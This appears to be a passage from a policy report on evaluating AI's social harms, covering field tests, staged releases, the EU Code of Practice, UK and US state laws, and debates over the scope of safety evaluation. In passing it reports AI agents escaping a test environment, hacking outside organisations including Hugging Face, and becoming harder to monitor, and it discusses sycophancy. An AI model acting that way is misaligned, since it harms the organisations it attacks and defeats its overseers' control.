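Reva Schwartz, ARIA's original programme lead, set out a larger plan with researchers from universities, companies and non-profits in *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes an AI system's *first-order effects*, its immediate outputs, from its *second-order effects*, the longer-term consequences of using it. For example, a benchmark might measure how accurately a system summarises documents, while a second-order question is whether staff who rely on the summaries make better decisions a year later.

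Schwartz and colleagues propose that an evaluation should begin with the people affected, who help to define the problem, the desired outcome and what would probably happen otherwise. Hundreds or thousands of volunteers would then use the system in a protected test environment. These field tests would run over days or weeks, so that evaluators could see how people adapt to the system. The proposal also calls for random assignment, blinding where possible, ethical protections for volunteers, and records of what people do as well as what the system produces. Benchmark answers can leak into a model's training data, but a developer would find it hard to anticipate the questions of thousands of different people.

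No institution currently does this work routinely. Schwartz and colleagues suggest testing hubs staffed by academics, companies and civil society groups. Organisations would bring their questions to a hub, members of the public would sign up as testers, and independent specialists would run the tests. The later *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes how to plan field tests and red teaming for the settings where organisations use AI. Two of the three also contributed to the paper by Schwartz and colleagues.

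Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but give no budget. They concede that even feedback from thousands of people does "not automatically ladder up to societal insights" about democracy, work or education. A hub could find that a writing tool improves each volunteer's job application, but it could not show how the tool affects competition for jobs when every applicant has it.

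### Releasing a system in stages

A developer could study that competition by releasing a system to some places before others, in an order chosen by lottery. Researchers would then compare the places that have the system with those that don't yet have it. Weidinger and colleagues list staged releases and pilot studies among the methods for measuring systemic impact, and note that researchers could randomise whole organisations.

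In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants competing for 100 interviews, a trial that gave an AI writing tool to only some applicants found an advantage that came partly at other applicants' expense. Suppose the developer instead gives the tool to everyone in some randomly chosen cities and to nobody in others. If people apply only for local jobs, the average chance of an interview is 10% in both groups of cities, and the comparison correctly shows that the tool has not helped applicants as a whole. The French trial of job-search help used a similar design.

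The same approach could improve the evidence on doctors' skills. If hospitals received colonoscopy software in random order, those still waiting would be the comparison group that the Polish and Norwegian studies lacked. Observers could also spend time in the hospitals and record how work changed. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which researchers found that an AI system had amplified unfair discrimination in a police force.

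#### How many regions a study needs

Whole regions are a costly unit to randomise, because people in the same region share an economy, schools and local news. Their outcomes tend to move together, so a thousand residents of one region provide much less information than a thousand people from all over the country. If researchers measure *m* people in each of *k* regions, the sample is worth about

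*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent people, where *ρ* is the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between regions.

Suppose that *ρ* is only 0.01. Measuring 1,000 people in each of 40 regions gives 40,000 people, but only as much information as about 3,640 independent people would. Measuring ten times as many people in the same regions raises that number only to about 3,960. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 12,600 independent people in two equal groups, so with 1,000 people per region the study would need nearly 140 regions. Records from before the release would reduce the number of regions needed, because researchers could compare each region with its own past.

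There are more workplaces than regions, but workplaces compete with one another. If a law firm with a new AI tool wins clients from a firm still waiting for it, the comparison counts those clients twice, as a gain for one firm and a loss for the other, and exaggerates the tool's effect. Comparing regions reduces this problem because more of the competition happens within each region, though remote work and national employers weaken the separation.

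#### Keeping the groups apart

A developer can't easily keep a public chatbot out of one city the way a hospital can withhold software from its staff. If many residents get around the restriction, the comparison will understate the chatbot's effect. People in the waiting regions may also use a competitor's chatbot. The study would then estimate what the new product adds to those already available, and would provide little evidence about the effect of AI as a whole. That estimate is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release the product more widely.

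A six-month waiting period is too short to detect the slow loss of a skill, but a longer one costs the developer sales, and its rivals may release similar systems in the meantime. Weidinger and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that a small pilot can miss effects that appear only when adoption is widespread.

Developers and public bodies would also have to share the work. Weidinger and Isaac argue that developers are best placed to test capabilities, and broader public stakeholders to assess effects on society. In a staged release, the developer controls who gets the system and when, but public bodies often hold the employment, health or schooling records that would show its effects.

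#### Ethical limits

A staged release exposes people to a system to find out whether it harms them. Volunteers in an ordinary trial can consent or withdraw, but a resident of a city chosen by lottery who declines to use a chatbot still has to compete for jobs with people who use it. People in places that get the system later may also lose out, as patients would if the software finds cancers that doctors miss. Weidinger and colleagues also note that companies' tests on users often don't receive the ethical scrutiny that psychology experiments do.

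A developer that releases a system everywhere on the same day exposes more people than a staged release would, still without asking those who don't use it, and leaves researchers with no comparison group. This is a good argument for staging a release that would happen anyway, but not for releasing a system that already appears dangerous. The argument is strongest when people can reverse the harm, as when a city withdraws a tool that lowers the quality of job applications, and weaker when the harm is permanent, such as a death linked to a chatbot.

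Researchers would therefore need to agree in advance which outcomes to watch, who can see the results as they arrive, and how large a harm would stop the next stage. They would have to set many of the limits on harm themselves, because few published measures come with a threshold.

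## Where governments and developers have drawn the line

Safety rules for advanced AI models cover only a few of the harms that researchers have tried to measure, mostly sudden and extreme ones such as an attack with a biological weapon. Lawmakers, ministers and companies have usually given reasons for leaving out slower or more diffuse harms, or for treating them less strictly.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

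The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has extra rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a risk is systemic if it

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models;
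- has "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", for example through products that other companies build on the model.

Discrimination in hiring clearly affects fundamental rights, and a biased model can spread it to every employer whose software relies on that model. But weaker models discriminate too, so it isn't obvious that the risk is specific to the most advanced ones.

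The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 participants (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). One of the chairs' main tasks was to decide which risks every signatory had to assess.

### How discrimination left the required list

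| Version of the Code | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Required |
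| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the original six risks. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories would have had to base their risk assessments on that list.

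The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains how its chairs chose the risks. Besides the Act's definition, they considered whether a harm could happen quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or come from a small number of people or events. They also considered practical matters, including whether developers could assess the risk themselves and whether anyone had already shown how to do so.

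These criteria favour sudden harms that somebody can already measure. A gradual loss of skill among doctors would score poorly on the speed criterion, and a developer can't assess effects on employment because it doesn't hold the payroll records it would need. The December list nevertheless included discrimination. The chairs gave the example of a model that passes illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products built on it.

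The second draft also listed additional risks for developers to consider, including threats to privacy, economic stability and human agency, and the danger that many organisations would depend on a few models and fail together. Torchio and Goodger write that this draft labelled large-scale discrimination as optional, but its text lists illegal discrimination among the required risks. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that discrimination became optional in the third draft. That draft's optional list also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as sexual images made without consent.

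### The drafters' reasons

The chairs' main reason was legal. They read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the special abilities of the most advanced models, and they did not think most risks to fundamental rights arose that way.

The drafters also argued that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. The other laws included the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. Their third reason, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the companies that build applications on it should be responsible for violations of human rights.

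Holding those companies responsible makes some sense. An employer knows which job it is filling and can compare the software's choices with the applicants' qualifications, while the model's developer may not know that the employer is using it. But the employer can't retrain the model, and CDT notes that the draft required developers to share very little about their training data with the companies using their models.

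CDT also found gaps in the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems in certain high-risk uses, so they may not cover a product outside those uses. The platform rules that require risk assessments cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection law may apply to a model, but regulators have to decide that case by case.

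CDT also disputed the claim about capabilities, citing research in which larger models were better at understanding African-American English but more prejudiced against people who use it. Bone and colleagues found a similar pattern for age in their hiring tests. The stage of training that most improved one model family's judgement of qualifications also made those models less favourable to older candidates. In such cases, developers can't easily separate a risk to equal treatment from progress in capability.

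### The legislators' protest

In March 2025 politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a public letter that they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They addressed it to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states.

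The legislators argued that the chairs had confused which developers have extra duties with which risks those developers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities, or its size and reach, to decide who has the duties. Once a developer has them, the legislators said, it must assess every kind of systemic risk its model poses, including risks that come from the number of people using it. They also objected that a code of practice shouldn't narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on.

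The Act's definition of systemic risk includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which supports the chairs. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Those examples would be hard to explain if the definition excluded nearly all discrimination.

### What the final Code requires

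The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, from attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
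- *Cyber offence*, where a model enables large, sophisticated attacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*, where a model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps. They first compile a list of candidates, drawing on examples in Appendix 1 such as public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, economic security and concentration of power. They then analyse the nature and sources of each candidate, and finally decide which ones are systemic.

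The second step includes the condition that had caused the dispute. Appendix 1 treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A developer considering whether its chatbot makes people emotionally dependent has to take the possibility seriously, since public mental health is among the examples. It could then conclude that the risk isn't systemic, since much weaker chatbots also foster attachment, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues found. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the new model's memory and skill at conversation made people far more attached than earlier models had.

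For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code must set a standard for what is acceptable, and may release the model only if it meets that standard. For the four specified risks, the standard must include measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do. For other systemic risks, developers may use different criteria where such levels aren't suitable, which helps with social harms because few researchers have proposed thresholds for them. The Code also allows many kinds of evidence besides benchmarks, such as surveys of people affected, consultations with communities and monitoring after release.

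Gilbert + Tobin describe the result as an attempt to "split the difference". Torchio and Goodger welcome the duty to consider mental health but want the Commission to do more about discrimination when it revises the Code.

The chairs repeated their reading of the law in a statement accompanying the final text. They wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They also urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their immediate concern was the number of companies affected. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs had written the Code for about 5 to 15 developers, but they expected hundreds of models to pass that threshold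 within a few years.

Social harms, and not only dramatic ones, could count as systemic under the chairs' test. If AI agents became able to do a week of an accountant's work unaided, and firms stopped hiring accountants, the job losses would come directly from a new capability. By the chairs' logic, those losses would be more likely to count as systemic than a stereotype that models have repeated for years.

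### Enforcement so far

Developers have had to meet these obligations since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

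The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. It soon used the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

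The best-known inquiry concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it the first test of the rules and notes doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

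All these questions concern cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission still refers to the wider list, at least in its public statements. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks. Uuk reports that an official advisory body also discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its work. But no publicly known case has yet required a developer to show how it decided whether discrimination or damage to mental health was systemic.

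Staffing may limit how many such cases the Commission can take on. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

A delay has also weakened the argument that other parts of the Act would protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The requirement that some organisations assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it also starts in December 2027. Until then, people treated unfairly by AI must rely mainly on older laws, such as those on equal treatment and data protection. The EU has acted faster on one harm from the third draft's optional list. Since 2 December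 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

### The UK's change of name

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its founding plan included evaluations of societal impacts such as psychological effects, biased output and systemic discrimination.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

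Kyle explained that he thought the public expected such an institute to deal with security, and he pointed to rapid progress over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to security. He also told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

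Neither does quite the same job as the institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for projects on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and health care. The institute, by contrast, has technical staff who test leading models before release through agreements with their developers. A ministry can move responsibility for bias to another programme without giving that programme the same access to unreleased models.

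In a statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This is hard to accept in full, because the founding plan had made discrimination part of the institute's evaluations.

The institute has nevertheless continued to study some of AI's effects on society. Its researchers took part in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and in the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues. In December 2025 it reported a survey in which a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction during the previous year. Its remit therefore still seems to cover persuasion and emotional dependence, perhaps because a hostile state or a fraudster could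 exploit them, but no longer bias.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

US state laws cover a narrower range of harms. California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" and to report serious safety incidents.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable, and a developer's model must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, and it must come from a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

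- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 instead concerned "critical harm" to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

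The single-incident condition excludes diffuse harm, however large the total. If hiring software wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants and each loses $20,000 in wages, the combined loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But each rejection is a separate event, lost wages aren't damage to property, and the software has done nothing on the list. The condition would also exclude 500 separate suicides to which a chatbot's replies contributed, because each is its own incident, even though the total is ten times the threshold for deaths.

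California's legislators said they passed SB 53 out of concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill and a report by experts he then asked for advice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as an effort to produce evidence. Governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own methods, makes them disclose the results, and gives officials ways to check them.

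The law can produce evidence only about what it covers. A developer that follows it will publish something about cyberattacks, but doesn't have to publish anything about employment or loneliness, where it holds data that outsiders lack.

California covers some of these harms in other laws. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have been required to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. State rules that took effect in October 2025 also apply anti-discrimination law to automated hiring tools. A harm that SB 53 leaves out may still be illegal, but its regulator will usually see one product or employer rather than the model that many of them use.

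### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on persuasion

Developers have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's first, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category because some of the model's writing had matched or beaten human writing at changing political opinions.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Under the new framework it tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three categories met the test: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves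 itself.

OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit these criteria. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as banning people from using its products for political campaigning, and finding and stopping influence operations. These measures address misuse by others, but do little about a chatbot that changes its users' opinions without anyone intending it.

The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy matters most for socio-technical harms. If a million people slowly lost a skill, the economic damage might be severe, but retraining could repair some of it. A developer could therefore exclude the harm even if it agreed that the damage was severe.

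Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must take extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. But the framework still classed the risk as misuse and required harm on a severe scale, so a companion app that gradually makes people dependent would probably not qualify.

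OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar evidence about similar models. Their frameworks differ mainly because OpenAI asked whether persuasion could cause a sudden or irreversible disaster, while Google DeepMind asked whether a model could become much better at manipulation than people are used to. Both companies have signed the EU's Code, which requires them to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess this risk for European regulators, even though it dropped it from its own framework three months before the Code appeared.

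### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It defines this as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. With 800 million users a week, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI announced the change two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

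OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are separate from its framework for catastrophic risks, so they can cover a harm that is common but seldom fatal without it having to meet the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. On a set of difficult conversations scored by automated graders, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

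Like ImpactBench's emotional dependence score, the percentage describes the chatbot's replies, while OpenAI's definition concerns the user's life. The 0.15% estimate comes closer to that definition because it is based on real users.

### The international reports

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. Its second edition, published in February 2026, has a chapter on systemic risks that covers two subjects, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The report uses "systemic" in its ordinary sense, to mean a risk to society at large. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups behind the EU's Code, which mentions economic security only as an example for developers to consider.

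The section on autonomy covers emotional dependence on AI companions, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, and the loss of skills, including the fall in detection among Polish doctors. The section on work describes little sign of lower employment overall but some sign of weaker demand for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Effects on autonomy and work can therefore count as risks from advanced AI even though researchers still disagree about their size.

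The second edition is narrower than the first, which also treated privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI industry as systemic risks, and had a separate section on bias. Its writers chose to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The EU's chairs gave a similar reason for their list, but the report's list is different because its writers judged that more capable models could change employment and human autonomy in new ways.

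The report describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI develops quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. The dilemma is especially severe for socio-technical harms, which researchers can rarely measure before a model's release.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an independent scientific panel with a broader remit. Its 40 experts assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and they issued a preliminary report in July 2026. They can examine inequality or employment without first showing that the effects are specific to the most advanced models, but their assessments don't bind governments or developers.

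## Should safety evaluation cover these harms?

Governments and companies mostly gave legal or practical reasons for leaving social harms out of their safety rules, but researchers also disagree about what safety evaluation is for. Some want it to focus on social harms, and others want to reserve it for disasters. Some think social harms need measuring, but by people other than those who test models. Others doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of harm, because slow social change might end in disaster.

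### The case for putting social harms at the centre

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, the forerunner of its safety institute. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objected that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not answer the most important questions. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their core argument that people use advanced technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy unless something stops them, so making AI safe includes protecting those values. Lazar and Nelson think a sociotechnical approach is also the only way to limit extreme risks.

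Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. He responds to the first International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs and a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters. These definitions leave out the user and the organisation. In Dobbe's view, evaluators who follow them measure reliability, which is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. For example, a highly accurate face recogniser can help someone persecute a minority, while flying stays safe despite occasional wrong weather forecasts because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a general-purpose model safe without saying where people will use it, and that simpler models may suit safety-critical work better.

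In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found safety research on noisy data, deliberate attacks, monitoring and many other topics. They conclude that tying AI safety to human extinction misdescribes the field and may drive away people who doubt predictions of extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review supports the claim that AI safety is a broad field more strongly than the claim that it is a social one. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and unusual values in data. The search terms included "robust", which favours engineering papers, and the reviewers excluded papers whose results applied only to one narrow use of AI. That rule would probably have excluded a study of doctors' skills in colonoscopy. The reviewers also list the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" as an open question.

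*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) starts from human rights. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope, yet it described several human decisions that had contributed to the incident. Domino and Weedon argue that when people think of risk as something inside a model, they leave it to the developer's technical staff and pay little attention to who is accountable and what redress a harmed person can get.

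The main reply is that this programme has no natural stopping point. If safety depends on every setting in which people use a model, a team testing a general-purpose model would have to study hospitals, schools, courts and millions of private conversations. Selbst and colleagues advise teams to include at least one social element. This helps a team building a risk score for a court, because it knows which judges will read the score, but a chatbot developer has no such obvious place to draw the boundary.

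### The case for a narrow scope

Supporters of a narrow scope point out that some harms can't be undone. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed millions, no later rule could repair the damage. An employer, by contrast, can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate at least some of the applicants. They conclude that a team with time for only a few tests should test first for harms that can't be undone.

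Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' loan decisions fair are different problems that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, also asked people to be precise about what worries them. Albergotti compares AI safety with the US agency that protects workers from physical injury. He thinks the agency would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no organisation can deal with every effect of AI, but he gives no figures for how scarce skilled evaluators are.

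A broad scope can also create political enemies. In early 2025 the new Trump administration suggested that federal agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, which included almost everyone at the US AI Safety Institute. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, argued for saving the institute and blamed the previous administration for defining AI safety so broadly that it made effective policy impossible and polarised the subject. Many people in Washington believed that the institute was trying to censor AI, although Ball knew of nothing it had published that supported this. By his account, a dispute over the race of historical figures in AI-generated pictures could have led the government to lose its ability to test models for help with biological weapons. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* also recommends that the agency focus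 on specific, realistic risks to national security and public safety.

Nelson answered in Albergotti's article that safety work on algorithms had always been broad, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that people judge distant catastrophes poorly, so their judgements shouldn't be the only guide to what researchers study.

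The comparison with workplace injuries supports leaving social harms out of a safety institute's work only if another body has the staff, data and legal powers to deal with them. The injury agency can leave discrimination alone because the United States has a separate commission for discrimination at work.

### Does a broad label hide a lack of progress?

A developer may also describe ordinary improvements in its models as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen:

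1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and used it as a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

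A correlation near 1 means a benchmark mostly shows which model is more capable. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to behave worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
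| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

A company could thus train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model is safer. But the results don't support leaving bias out of safety evaluation. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability, and most of the bias tests they examined meet that standard. Sycophancy meets it too, since developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Some benchmarks used in research on supervising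 very advanced AI do not meet it, including GPQA, which had a correlation of 0.78 with general capability.

Scores on two bias tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.76 for Winogender, whose approach many evaluators borrowed to measure bias, and 0.77 for a version of BBQ that supplies the facts needed to answer each question. BBQ's designers included that version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a measure of safety.

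A test that correlates weakly with general capabilities may still be invalid. CrowS-Pairs, for example, has a low correlation but defines stereotypes vaguely. Harms whose tests correlate strongly with capabilities can still matter, because people benefit from receiving fewer false answers whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, so the figures may differ for current models.

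### Measuring the harms elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that leads the reader to a malicious web page. The email may contain nothing suspicious, and the model that writes it is not given the page, so it could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing all emails. Filters that check links and senders are a better defence because they have the information the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in disinformation and biological weapons, and conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

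Their essay is mainly about misuse, but its reasoning applies to many social harms. A bank's regulator can compare loan decisions with repayments, and a statistics office can link people's use of AI to their pay, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. An AI developer can't do either of these things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* also calls for a wider range of people and expertise. It warns that risk management designed around the technical staff of large companies will suit those companies without reducing harm enough.

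*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some remedies belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, writing that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on faulty legal or medical advice. Sycophancy is another case where studying the model makes sense, because a developer can make one change that affects millions of conversations, while a regulator of therapists has no authority over a general-purpose chatbot.

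Bodies outside AI companies may also lack the necessary powers. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. According to a summary in *AI, Protest and Surveillance* (2026), by Amnesty in Salisbury & South Wiltshire, existing British laws apply mainly when someone puts a system to use, so they hold its users responsible rather than its designers. Regulators can't test systems before release or block them, and developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator able to enforce its decisions. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). For now,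 if British bodies outside the companies took over the measurement of social harms, they couldn't demand access to the models.

### When slow change is the catastrophe

All these arguments assume that evaluators can tell catastrophic harms from social ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route from one to the other that involves no sudden attack and no AI system that disobeys its instructions. Their argument has six steps:

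1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may produce those outcomes more efficiently.
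5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying.
6. People could end up permanently unable to affect what happens to them, or even to secure food and housing.

About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as staff and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil, which tend to listen less to their citizens. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would keep people fed, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

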